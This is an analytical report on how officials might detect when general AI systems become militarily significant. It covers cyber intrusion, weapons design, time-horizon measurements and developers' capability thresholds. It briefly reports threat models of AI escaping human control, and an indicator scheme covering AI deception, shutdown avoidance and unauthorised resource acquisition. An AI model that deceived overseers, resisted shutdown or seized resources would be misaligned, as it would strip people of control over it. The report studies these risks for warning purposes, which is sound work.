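# Early signs that a general AI system has become militarily significant

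## What would count as a militarily significant threshold, and what makes a good early signal?

A general AI system is a model that can do many kinds of intellectual work, such as writing software, summarising intelligence reports and planning experiments. Private companies develop the strongest of these systems and sell access to them for commercial use. Some of the abilities customers pay for would also be useful in a conflict between states, and a government would like to know that a system has them before a rival uses it.

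*Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (Mitre, 2025) asks what the US government would do if a leading AI company announced that its next model could supply, at the touch of a button, the equivalent of a million programmers, each as capable as the top 1 percent of human ones. Jim Mitre, a vice president of the policy research organisation RAND, put this question to a US Senate cybersecurity subcommittee in March 2025. The scenario involves a company's upcoming product rather than a weapon, and the government learns what the product can do from the announcement, when it is late to start preparing. Early signals are whatever officials could have noticed in the months before.

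Mitre listed five problems that could come from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system at or above human level across a wide variety of cognitive tasks. One is a sudden "wonder weapon", such as a system so good at finding and exploiting holes in an enemy's computer defences that a first cyber strike leaves the enemy unable to strike back. Another is a systemic shift, in which no single weapon matters much but widespread use of AI changes the balance between forces that hide and forces that search, or between a few precise weapons and masses of cheap ones. AI could also act as a "malicious mentor" that guides non-experts through making dangerous weapons. It could act on its own, beyond the control of the people who built it. Finally, the race to build AGI could make states nervous enough to start a war.

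An AI system crosses a militarily significant threshold when it could, if used, materially change what a state can do to a rival or defend against. A wonder weapon would clearly qualify, and so would a system that made hidden forces easy to find. A malicious mentor also qualifies, because a state would have to protect itself against many more people. An AI that escapes control fits less well, since no state is using it.

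Instability can arise even if no system crosses the threshold. Karl Mueller, in a chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), points out that leaders act on what they believe about a technology. If they fear that a rival is close to a disarming first strike, they may attack to prevent it, even if such a strike is technically infeasible. False alarms can therefore do harm, so raising the alarm at every possible sign is not a safe policy.

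The word "materially" puts the threshold well below world domination. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes a "dominance doctrine", whose supporters expect the first builder of superintelligent AI to be able to neutralise every opponent with few resources, and a "replacement doctrine", whose supporters expect a great deal of automation but no military technology that lets one actor prevail over all the rest. The political scientist James Fearon, writing in the same collection as Mueller, doubts that AGI could deliver a reliable first strike against a well-prepared nuclear power, because the task is enormously complex, nobody could rehearse it in the real world, and the defender can use decoys, randomise its movements or disconnect its systems from outside networks. Fearon may well be right, but the threshold defined here doesn't require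 a reliable first strike. A state that could read its rival's military traffic, or track its submarines somewhat better than before, would have gained a material advantage even if the rival's nuclear weapons still deterred it.

Three candidates make the definition more concrete.

The most immediate threshold is the ability to break into defended military networks. A system would cross it if it could start outside a professionally guarded network and gain control of something important inside, at a speed or scale that human teams cannot match.

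Using AI to design new weapons, or to advance the science behind them, would take longer to have a military effect, but the effect could be larger. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, describes a hypothetical in which AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times faster by 2030. By 2040 the field would have made a century of progress at the old rate. Missile submarines deter an attack because they are hard to find, and the United States is planning a new class of them on the assumption that they will stay hard to find for decades. The paper's other examples include radar-absorbing coatings, denser batteries for unmanned craft and new ways to break encryption. As Mitre told the senators, knowing how to build a weapon is not the same as building it, so a new design would still have to be tested and manufactured before it had a military effect.

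The remaining candidate is expert labour in bulk, which is what Mitre's question describes. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) summarises a meeting in the US Capitol at which one speaker defined AGI as "millions of programmers limited not by their speed or ability, but solely by compute" (the chips and processing power that train and run AI models). Such a workforce could write military software, search through intercepted messages or check the design of a missile. This threshold is the least clear of the three. A network is either broken into or it isn't, but the extra labour could range from a thousand engineers to a million, and somebody has to decide how many it takes to start shifting the military balance.

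### Ability, fielding and the balance of power

A model may gain an ability years before a military fields it, and the balance of power may change years after that, but discussions of military AI often treat these three events as one.

In the network intrusion example, if a company's own tests show that a new model can break into well-defended systems, the ability exists even if nobody outside the company knows. Fielding comes later, when a military gets access to the model, connects it to its own tools, trains people to work with it, settles who may authorise an operation and chooses targets. The balance of power changes later still, and only if the rival fails to repair its networks or to obtain something similar. It may never change, because both sides could field the same ability in the same month and end up roughly where they started.

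Much of the expert writing emphasizes fielding. In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), the political scientist Michael Horowitz argued that AI is an enabler with many uses, more like electricity or the internal combustion engine than a missile or a tank. Perry World House's *The Path of Most Resistance* adds that AGI would have to be joined to hardware or infrastructure, such as a fighter jet or a pipeline, to have a military effect. Mitre concluded from the history of military innovation that being able to adopt a technology matters more than inventing it first. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, made much the same point to Pruet and colleagues, comparing a military that cannot absorb AI to a person at a feast with their jaw wired shut.

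All of this is a good reason to study adoption, but not to wait for it. The ability comes first, so anyone who wants the longest possible notice has to look for signs of the ability and accept that very little will follow some of them. A signal is a false alarm only if the system does not cross the threshold, which depends on what the system could do if somebody used it.

### The objection that no threshold exists

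Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, reject the idea of a threshold. They view AI as a "normal technology" that will spread through society over decades, as electricity did. In their 2025 essay *AGI is not a milestone*, they contrast AGI with the atomic bomb. Everybody could recognise that the Manhattan Project had succeeded when the bomb exploded, and the bomb had an immediate effect on the war. They expect AGI to have neither a clear moment of success nor an immediate effect.

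They also argue that AI systems are superhuman at some things and worse than a toddler at others, and that the gap between a general ability and a useful product varies greatly by field. People who disagree about whether a given model counts as AGI are often thinking of different fields. Defining AGI by test scores rewards companies for beating the tests. A definition based on effects on the world depends on the world as much as on the system, so people could apply it only in retrospect.

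The other part is about power. They define capability as a system's capacity to solve specified tasks correctly, and power as the ability to change the environment. Power depends on what people allow the system to do and on how far they have rebuilt their organisations around it. That rebuilding takes decades, so a lead of a few months in building models matters little. Such leads are also short, because knowledge of how to build models leaks quickly between countries. When they wrote, they put Chinese companies at most 6 to 12 months behind American ones. If they are right, the "threshold" that an official wants to be warned about will not be crossed on any particular day.

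This argument is persuasive about AGI and the economy, but it applies only partly to military affairs, and a note in the essay says that it leaves military AI aside. The main reason for caution comes from a paper the same two authors published a year later with the Knight First Amendment Institute. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* says that an attacker can cause harm without going through the slow process of organisational adoption. Its case for calm about misuse rests instead on the balance between attack and defence. It notes that automated tools for finding software flaws have outperformed unaided humans for years, and that they became part of the defence because defenders had them too.

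A military hacking unit is more like their attacker than like a national economy, because it is small, already works with software, and can try a new model on a real problem within weeks. The point about slow diffusion is therefore weak for network intrusion, although the point about defenders still stands. Slow diffusion matters more for expert labour in bulk, since an army that suddenly had a million programmers would need a long time to find useful work for them. Weapons design falls somewhere in between.

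The unevenness is easier to deal with, because one can define a threshold for a single named task even if "general intelligence" has no agreed meaning. A test can settle whether a system can, without expert help, take control of a specified kind of network, against a specified standard of defence, in at least half of its attempts and for less than a given sum. It can do so even if there is no way to tell whether the system is generally intelligent. Unevenness is also a reason to define thresholds by task, since a model may pass this test and still fail to book a holiday. Pruet and colleagues call systems with extraordinary abilities in narrow areas "spiky AI", and give cybersecurity as their example. The participants in the Capitol meeting came to a similar view, and the policy options listed by the Federation of American Scientists include signposts that mark operational thresholds, such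 as working autonomously over long periods, instead of academic test scores.

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has already declared such a threshold crossed. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Six Reasons Claude Mythos Is an Inflection Point for AI*, he judged at the end of 2025 that advanced AI had for the first time found large numbers of "zero days", software flaws unknown to the people who could fix them. Anthropic's model Claude Mythos made the same ability famous in 2026, although Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) notes that sceptics thought the company was exaggerating.

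Narrowing the question has drawbacks. Someone must choose the success rate and the standard of defence, and the choice is partly arbitrary. The test network may be easier to break into than a real one. There will also be several thresholds, so a warning has to name the task it is about. For example, a defence ministry needs to be told that "models will probably be able to break into networks like yours by the summer", because "powerful AI is near" is too vague to be useful.

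Narayanan and Kapoor think AI is unlikely to improve itself without limit. But they grant that they could be wrong, so they consider early warning systems for such self-improvement important.

### Indications and warning

Intelligence services use a method called indications and warning to watch for events they cannot observe directly. In the United States, it grew out of two surprises, the Soviet atomic test of 1949 and the North Korean invasion of South Korea in 1950. According to The Steady State's *Indicators In Intelligence Analysis*, American agencies drew up long lists of things the Soviet Union might do before an attack, such as moving supplies, changing commanders or deploying troops in unusual places. A National Indications Center, founded in 1954, maintained such lists.

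An analyst works backward from the feared event. If the event is an attack in three months, the analyst lists what the rival would have to do first and which of those preparations would be visible. An indicator is something one would expect to see if the event were coming, while an indication is something somebody has actually seen. "The rival calls up its reserve doctors" can stay on a list for thirty years as an indicator, and it becomes an indication when a report arrives that the doctors have received their letters. *A Handbook of Warning Intelligence* (Grabo, 1972), a manual from inside the National Indications Center, treats indicator lists and the compiling of indications as separate work, with a chapter on each.

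A list of signs written in advance helps keep an analyst from finding meaning in whatever turns up. The analyst also needs a separate record of which signs have been observed, because otherwise a plausible story about what might happen can start to feel like evidence.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* has applied the method to a related problem, AI systems that escape human control. It names seven indicators, including deception, efforts to avoid shutdown and the unauthorised acquisition of resources, and collects documented cases of each, graded from 0 to 5. Behaviour seen only in research settings or controlled tests is level 1, isolated incidents in real use are level 2, and a fundamental failure of control that corrective measures cannot repair is level 5. A military version could use similar grading, treating a successful intrusion in a developer's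 own laboratory as weaker evidence than repeated success against networks that outsiders built and defended.

In some respects AI is harder to assess than the Soviet army was. Analysts knew from earlier wars what mobilisation looks like, but nobody has a comparable record of AI systems crossing military thresholds, so the list of indicators is largely informed guesswork. There is also less to see. Pruet and colleagues raise the possibility that significant discoveries could happen inside a data centre with little visible from outside, which would make traditional indicators less useful and create entirely new ones.

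The method also failed at times in the military warning work it was designed for. In 1975 Cambodian forces seized the American merchant ship *Mayaguez*. According to a memorandum in the CIA's *Indication and Warning* file, there were ample indicators beforehand, but no warning analyst recognised them. Warning analysts covered huge areas, in one case all political and military affairs in the Middle East and Africa, and the specialists who might have noticed something odd became involved too late. The same problem could arise with AI. A generalist on a warning desk may not know whether a jump in a test score is routine or alarming, and many of the people who do know work for the companies. Mitre advised the government to make sure that its own national security staff understand the current state of the technology, since the government is not developing it.

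Analysts cannot count on a conclusive signal. Regan Copple's *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning* (2025) describes a meeting of officers who all agreed that unambiguous warning of war exists. They then disputed each other's descriptions of it, and after more than 90 minutes they disagreed more than when they began. Copple argues that dividing warnings into ambiguous and unambiguous ones gives policymakers a false sense of security and leads them to delay acting while they wait for certainty that may never come.

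### Four questions for any signal

If every signal is ambiguous to some degree, the useful thing is to know in what way. Four questions bring that out:

1. How early does it come? The interval between the first appearance of a signal and the crossing of the threshold is its lead time. A sign that tends to appear before the crossing is a leading indicator. One that appears afterwards may still be worth having, but it gives no warning.
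2. Who can see it? Some signs are public. Others are visible only to a developer's staff, its suppliers or a government with legal powers or spies. An excellent signal that never reaches anyone with the authority to act is worth little.
3. What else could cause it? A company may buy more chips because its model is about to become dangerous, or because it has more customers. What counts is how much more probable the signal is if the threshold is near than if it is not, a number that statisticians call the likelihood ratio. If the signal is equally probable either way, it carries no information, however dramatic it looks.
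4. How easily can someone hide or fake it? A developer or a state may conceal progress to keep a lead. It may also exaggerate, to impress investors or frighten a rival.

Very early signs tend to have many possible causes, because so much can still happen between the sign and the event, while signs that leave little doubt tend to come late. An analyst who demands certainty will therefore have more missed warnings (threshold crossings that no signal revealed in time), and one who reacts to every early sign will have more false alarms.

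Lead time alone also overstates what a government gets. It has to notice the signal, confirm it, decide what to do and do it, and all of that uses up the interval. What remains is the usable warning:

usable warning = lead time − time to notice, confirm, decide and act

In a hypothetical case, a signal appears nine months before a model becomes able to break into defended military networks. Officials take three months to notice and confirm it, because they have to find experts and run their own tests. They take another four to decide and act, and spend most of that time repairing the most exposed systems. This leaves two months to spare. If confirmation takes six months instead, the repairs finish a month after the model gains the capability, even though the signal was right and everyone did their job.

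Some of these steps can overlap. If the government in this example starts its four months of work on the day the signal appears and confirms the signal in the meantime, it finishes five months before the crossing instead of two. The risk is that it spends the money on a false alarm. That risk is small for repairs that would be worth making anyway, which is why the participants in the Capitol meeting kept returning to "no-regrets" measures, according to the Federation of American Scientists' summary. The risk is very large for a step such as sabotaging a rival's data centre.

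Whether a warning comes early enough to be useful depends on the planned response as much as on the signal. Nine months is ample time to change passwords, barely enough to repair a large network, and far too little to replace a class of submarines.

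## What does the length of tasks AI can finish alone tell an analyst?

The public signal with the longest record is the length of the tasks that AI models can finish without help. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, has estimates going back to GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and many forecasts of AI progress build on its chart. The chart shows each model's time horizon, which is how long a task can take a human before an AI agent's predicted success rate falls below a stated level, usually 50 percent. An agent here is a model that works through a task by itself using tools such as a command line.

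### How METR arrives at a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, using 170 tasks. In one of the easiest, the agent has to pick the shell script out of four files, which takes a person about three seconds. Finding and fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes a person about nine minutes. In one of the longest, the agent has to make a program for testing trading strategies run thirty times faster, which takes a specialist eight hours.

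METR first hired professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, and timed them on the tasks. It took the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts as the length of each task. It had no human times for 21 tasks, so it estimated their lengths itself.

Agents then attempt the same tasks, typically six to eight times each, and METR counts every attempt as a pass or a fail. Agents usually pass the short tasks and fail the long ones, with a blurred region in between. To find the middle of that region, METR fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve to each agent's results:

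$$p = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here *p* is the agent's chance of success, *t* is the time the task takes a human, and *h* and β are estimated by the fit. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is one half, so *h* is the 50 percent time horizon. β measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Setting *p* to 0.8 gives the 80 percent horizon, which is *h* divided by 4 to the power 1/β.

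A hypothetical agent with a 50 percent horizon of 12 hours and a β of 1 should succeed on 80 percent of three-hour tasks and 20 percent of 48-hour tasks. Real curves were somewhat flatter in the first study, where Kwa and colleagues found 80 percent horizons four to six times shorter than the 50 percent ones.

A 12-hour horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an agent can complete, not how long it can run. The agent may need far less than 12 hours. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they often write in one go what a person writes and corrects in stages. A thousand-hour horizon requires work whose parts depend on one another, rather than a thousand separate one-hour problems. Debugging a complicated system is like this when every repair exposes a new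 fault.

The 50 percent success rate that defines a model's horizon is an average across tasks, and the model's chance of success on any one task can be much higher or lower. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Length is therefore only a rough guide to how hard a task is for a model, and letting the model try again helps with some tasks but not others.

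### The record since 2019

GPT-2 had a horizon of two seconds, and OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, had one of 110 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon of the best models doubled every 207 days between those two releases, which is the source of the "seven months" that people still quote. They extrapolated this trend and estimated that the horizon would reach one working month (167 hours) between mid-2028 and mid-2031.

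That rate is now out of date. In January 2026 METR released Time Horizon 1.1, which has 228 tasks, including 31 that take people eight hours or more, up from 14. On the new set, horizons have doubled every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024.

Part of this speed-up comes from the change in tasks. The new set lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35 and 57 percent and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55 percent, which makes the trend line steeper. METR thinks the added tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones. But progress also sped up on the old tasks alone, where the doubling time was 196 days for the whole period, 165 days since 2023 and 109 days since 2024.

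Errors in the human completion times affect the growth rate less than they affect any single model's horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis posted on the forum LessWrong, carried the uncertainty in those times through to the results. The doubling time moved by less than 10 percent in every variation, whereas a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If METR's professionals all took twice as long as they should have, every horizon would be double its correct length, but the slope of the trend would stay the same. METR may have had stronger people on the harder tasks, which could bias the slope, but ErnestScribbler did not have the data to test this.

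One doubling in task length may also represent more progress than another. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) refitted the data for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes people. Between about two and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI. A jump from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold. GPT-4 started near the bottom of that easy range in 2023, so some of the later growth may reflect little gain in ability. This can't explain the most recent growth, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet had already reached an hour in early 2025, and a year later Anthropic's best public model was at about 12 hours.

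METR published its latest update on 20 November 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present results from public models on abilities that could speed up AI development, and conclude that these abilities are also getting harder to measure. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of coverage in MIT Technology Review, says the update adds tasks far longer than the old ones, as well as more open-ended ones. Some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but models are weaker at tasks that need judgment than at coding.

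Two of the new exercises involve judgment. In one, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. In the other, they designed new tests for AI systems, which METR's researchers then graded. According to the summary, METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed tests useful, yet newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 were graded "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. These statements are hard to reconcile. Perhaps a test could clear the bar without being useful, or perhaps the first statement is about weaker models. Either way, judgment lags behind coding but is improving. Matt Putz, who co-wrote the update, expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish, which would make them hard to extrapolate.

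### From twelve hours to a working month

An analyst can use the trend in task length to estimate when AI will be able to finish tasks of a given length alone. Few other signals provide a date. The analyst can do the calculation by hand, and it also shows how uncertain the date is.

METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had a 50 percent horizon of about 12 hours. Going from 12 hours to a working month of 167 hours takes log₂(167/12), or about 3.8 doublings. Since 2024, the horizon on METR's old tasks has doubled every 3.6 months, which is midway between the two rates on the newer set. At that rate, the horizon would reach a working month after 14 months, in April 2027. At the older rate of one doubling every seven months, it would take 27 months, until May 2028.

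But the 12 hours are themselves uncertain. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives the 95 percent confidence interval as 5.3 to 66 hours. Repeating the sum from both ends gives these dates:

| Horizon in February 2026 | Doublings to 167 hours | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.3 hours | 5.0 | 18 months (August 2027) | 35 months (January 2029) |
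| 12 hours | 3.8 | 14 months (April 2027) | 27 months (May 2028) |
| 66 hours | 1.3 | 5 months (July 2026) | 9 months (November 2026) |

The earliest and latest dates are two and a half years apart, and all of them start from one measurement of one model. Suppose that a month-long horizon marked the threshold, and that a government needed seven months to notice, confirm, decide and act, as in the earlier example. If growth was fast and the government started on the day of the model's release, it would finish seven months early if the true horizon was 12 hours, but two months late if it was 66 hours.

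The interval is so wide because there are few very long tasks to test on. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the times for the rest. In March, METR (2026) reviewed the other sources of error. None of the tasks was over 30 hours long. Leaving out the tasks that METR had published lowered Opus 4.6's horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, which would make the dates in the middle row about three to five months later. Anthropic said that it had not trained the model on the published tasks, and METR suspects that the drop only shows how much a few tasks can change the estimate.

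A model's estimated horizon can fall when its performance improves. Opus 4.6 occasionally failed very easy tasks, which made the fitted curve shallower. When METR recalculated as if the model had passed every task under 15 minutes, the curve became steeper and the estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to nine. Most of the alternative methods METR tried also lowered the recent 50 percent horizons, but ErnestScribbler found that accounting for failed human attempts raises horizons by 28 to 47 percent.

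The choice of success rate changes the projected date about as much as the statistical uncertainty does. At an 80 percent success rate, Opus 4.6's horizon was only a little over an hour. Reaching a month from there would take about seven doublings, or more than two years at the fast rate and more than four at the slow one.

The 167-hour figure is roughly a month's work, and nobody has shown that a model becomes militarily significant when it can finish tasks of that length. An analyst concerned with a particular military task would have to estimate how long it takes skilled people and use that estimate instead.

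### A forecast that was too low

Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, made a careful prediction with this measure and had to withdraw it within two months. On 14 January 2026, when the best measured model had a horizon of about five hours, Cotra predicted that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20 percent chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20 percent chance of more than about 40. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours, but Cotra chose a higher figure because progress might be speeding up.

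Opus 4.6 then reached about 12 hours, only one doubling below the prediction with ten months left. By early March, Cotra no longer found it very plausible that agents would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks in December. She guessed that the horizon would be over 100 hours by then, if anyone could measure it.

The 12-hour estimate alone would not justify so large a revision, because the interval is so wide, but Cotra had other grounds. The test set contained 19 software engineering tasks estimated to take more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. Outside the test set, agents had written imperfect versions of a web browser and a C compiler from very precise specifications, projects that would take a person weeks or months. An analyst who looked only at the trend line would have been slower to notice this progress.

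Cotra's essay also gives a reason to doubt the measure itself. An hour of debugging is nearly impossible to divide among several people, because each step depends on the one before, but a month-long project can be divided and a project of several years has to be. If long projects are mostly bundles of shorter ones, agents that can reliably do 80 hours of work might make progress on projects of any size, with some agents assigning pieces to the rest. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, since dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months. To the extent that it does work, getting from a one-month horizon to a one-year horizon could take much less time than the number of doublings suggests, and the one-year horizon would be the wrong signal for an official to wait for.

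### Ways to misread the chart

METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They are self-contained and clearly specified, and a program can usually check whether the agent succeeded. Developers also find it easiest to train models on tasks with these features. METR found similar exponential growth in time horizons in other fields, but from very different starting points, and expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. An analyst therefore can't use a 12-hour horizon in software to estimate the horizon for planning a naval exercise or interpreting sonar recordings.

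METR's task times also come from professionals who, like new contractors, had no prior knowledge of each task's context. When Kwa and colleagues tried the method on a few real repairs to METR's own software, contractors took five to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it, and the agents' results fitted the contractors' times. If that ratio held generally, a 167-hour task would take somebody who knew the system well between nine and 33 hours. This difference matters a great deal for a defence ministry that hopes to replace its own experienced engineers, but less for an intruder, who is new to the network anyway.

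A 50 percent success rate is also a low standard for many operations. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) explores a simple model in which an agent has the same chance of going wrong in every minute of a task, as measured in human time. An agent that succeeds on half of 12-hour tasks would then succeed on a quarter of 24-hour tasks, and would reach 99 percent only on tasks of about ten minutes. METR's curve has a quite different shape, but with a β of 1 it gives a similar figure of about seven minutes. Nobody has measured these 99 percent figures. METR does not publish them because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could spoil the result.

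How much an agent's failure rate matters depends on how much harm a failure would do. A commander can't use an agent that has an even chance of giving away a secret operation, but a group searching a thousand programs for one usable flaw can tolerate failing on most of them.

The old test set also had an upper limit on what it could measure reliably. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to the chart in May 2026, it included a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. From then until the November update, the chart could show that a model was above 16 hours but could not reliably distinguish 20 hours from 200. It therefore could not have confirmed or refuted the July 2026 date in the projection above.

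METR has limited capacity, so some models never get an estimate, and it asks readers not to treat its list as a complete record of the most capable models. It named Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3 among the recent models it had no estimate for. Testing a model usually takes at least one or two weeks, and the result is published only once the model is public and METR is confident in the estimate. This delay after release is small compared with the errors in the projection. The months a model may spend inside the company before release matter more, and the chart leaves them out.

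### The contrast with real work

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, has tested models on its own staff's work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a test built from tasks that employees do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The models had to gather context and use tools, and people judged the results as they would a colleague's work. In October the two highest-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65 percent.

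The next month, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported on those two newer models and four others. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, although Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra are at the top of Epoch's index of general capability. So these two models still fell short of an ordinary colleague in a small research office, even though their predecessors could already do half of a set of 12-hour software tasks.

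The two results are compatible. A score of 65 percent means a piece of work met about two thirds of a list of requirements, and the missing third may make it unusable until a person finishes it. Epoch's tasks are also a small sample from one unusual workplace. Still, they resemble the staff work of a ministry or a headquarters more than METR's software tasks do, so an analyst who expects AI to supply expert labour in bulk should give the result on them a good deal of weight.

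The writer Ramez Naam draws a harsher conclusion in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), which compares horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with figures that OpenAI and Google have published about their internal use of AI. For the same models, the extrapolated horizons at 80 percent success are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best models of September 2026, an extrapolation from Epoch's index gives 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's estimate. By that ratio, OpenAI's agents reached 80 percent reliability only on jobs that take a person about 12 minutes.

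The gap is evidence that clean tests overstate what the models can do, but it is less clear that they overstate it a hundredfold. METR did not measure the longer figure, which is a reconstruction. An 80 percent horizon is also very sensitive to failures unrelated to task length. If a fifth of the jobs employees give an agent are impossible or badly explained, the agent can't exceed 80 percent at any length, and its 80 percent horizon shrinks to almost nothing however good it is at the rest. Newsroom America reports that people disagree about how to interpret OpenAI's results.

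The two kinds of error have different consequences for a warning analyst. Cotra's forecast was too low because the models improved faster than the trend. Naam and Hong warn against reading too much into high scores. A single correction, such as dividing every horizon by ten, would fix neither problem, because the right discount depends on the task. The discount is probably small for finding a flaw in a program that the agent can run and test repeatedly, and large for drafting a campaign plan that only experienced officers can judge.

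### What changes when there is an opponent

Hardly any of this evidence comes from tests where someone tried to make the agent fail. Five of the tasks in the first study involved writing code that is robust to an adversary. Kwa and colleagues also rated many of the tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether resources were limited and whether the environment changed while the agent worked. Models did worse on messier tasks than on cleaner ones of the same length, but improved at a similar rate on both. This suggests that messiness delays progress but doesn't stop it.

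Unlike a merely messy environment, an opponent deliberately works against the agent. In METR's tests, every attempt at a task starts from the same position. In a real intrusion, a defender who notices the first attempt can change the passwords, disconnect machines or leave false documents for the intruder to find. The second attempt then faces a better guarded network, so a 50 percent success rate in the laboratory doesn't translate into a 75 percent chance of success in two tries.

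Breaking into a defended network includes a lot of work that no defender can interfere with. An attacker can get a copy of the target's software, search it for flaws and test an attack in private. This work closely resembles METR's tasks because it is technical, success is easy to check, and the agent can fail a hundred times and use up nothing but computing time. A long horizon is fairly good evidence that a model can do this part, or soon will. It is much weaker evidence that the model can then move through a live network without alerting anyone and decide when to stop.

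At the weapons design threshold, a model with a long horizon could write and run simulations for weeks, but the measure doesn't show whether it would choose a promising idea, and the November results on judgment are a reason to doubt that it would. The threshold for expert labour in bulk looks closest to what METR measures, especially if the work is military software with a clear specification. An opponent matters less there in the short run, because enemy action rarely interrupts programming work.

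A long horizon is only modest evidence that a military threshold is near, because horizons would rise anyway as developers build agents that customers will pay to do a day's programming without supervision. A short horizon is more informative, at least about general models working alone. In 2023, when GPT-4 managed tasks of three or four minutes, an official could be confident that no public model would take over a guarded network by itself. At 12 hours or more, the official can't rule this out from the horizon alone and needs a test of that particular ability.

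## Can tests of dangerous capabilities show that the threshold is near?

An official who wants to know whether a model can break into a guarded network can have someone test it on that task, if the length of the tasks it can finish doesn't settle the question. Structured tests of what a model can do are called capability evaluations, and developers and governments run many of them in areas with security consequences. The result is direct evidence of an ability, so it has fewer innocent explanations than a long time horizon does. It also comes later, because there has to be a model to test.

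### How companies turn test results into thresholds

The leading developers publish safety frameworks, which name the abilities they consider dangerous and the precautions they will take when a model has them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines two capability levels, High and Critical. The company will not release a model at the High level until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. At the Critical level, it also requires safeguards during development, even if it never plans to release the model.

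OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) sets out two ways a model can reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. The first is being able to find unknown flaws "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems" and write working exploits for them without human intervention. (An exploit is code that uses a flaw to make a system do what the attacker wants.) The second is being able to plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target, given only a high-level goal. A model with either ability would be at or close to the point where it could break into defended military networks.

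Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of 2025 listed cyber operations as an ability to investigate but set no formal threshold for them. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), which follows the order of the technical report on Claude Mythos 5.2, also covers the cyber results in a separate chapter from the evaluations under the policy. An official therefore can't count on Anthropic to announce, as OpenAI does, that a model has crossed a cyber threshold.

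The two companies are closer on weapons. In OpenAI's 2025 framework, a model reached the High level if it could meaningfully help novices make known biological or chemical threats, and the Critical level if it could help experts develop a highly dangerous new one or complete the whole production cycle without people. Anthropic's 2025 policy likewise separated help for people with basic technical training from substantial help for a state weapons programme that already has experts. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for new biological and chemical weapons, along with one for AI-accelerated research, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI is rewriting its framework.

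These thresholds leave out much of what a defence ministry would worry about. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria. They found that the companies concentrate on a few preset categories of risk, such as cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction, and that most make almost no commitments to look for other risks. A model that made missile submarines easy to locate might not cross any company's threshold.

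Parts of OpenAI's Critical threshold are measurable. Testers can run an exploit to see whether it works, check the logs for human help, and ask the software's maintainers whether they knew of the flaw. But OpenAI doesn't specify how many systems count as "many" or what makes a system "hardened". In OpenAI's summer 2026 assessment, its model Astra solved every task in the ExploitBench benchmark. In expert-led tests, it also found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks. OpenAI judged that these results amounted to "many" critical systems, but another company could have judged otherwise and rated the model only High.

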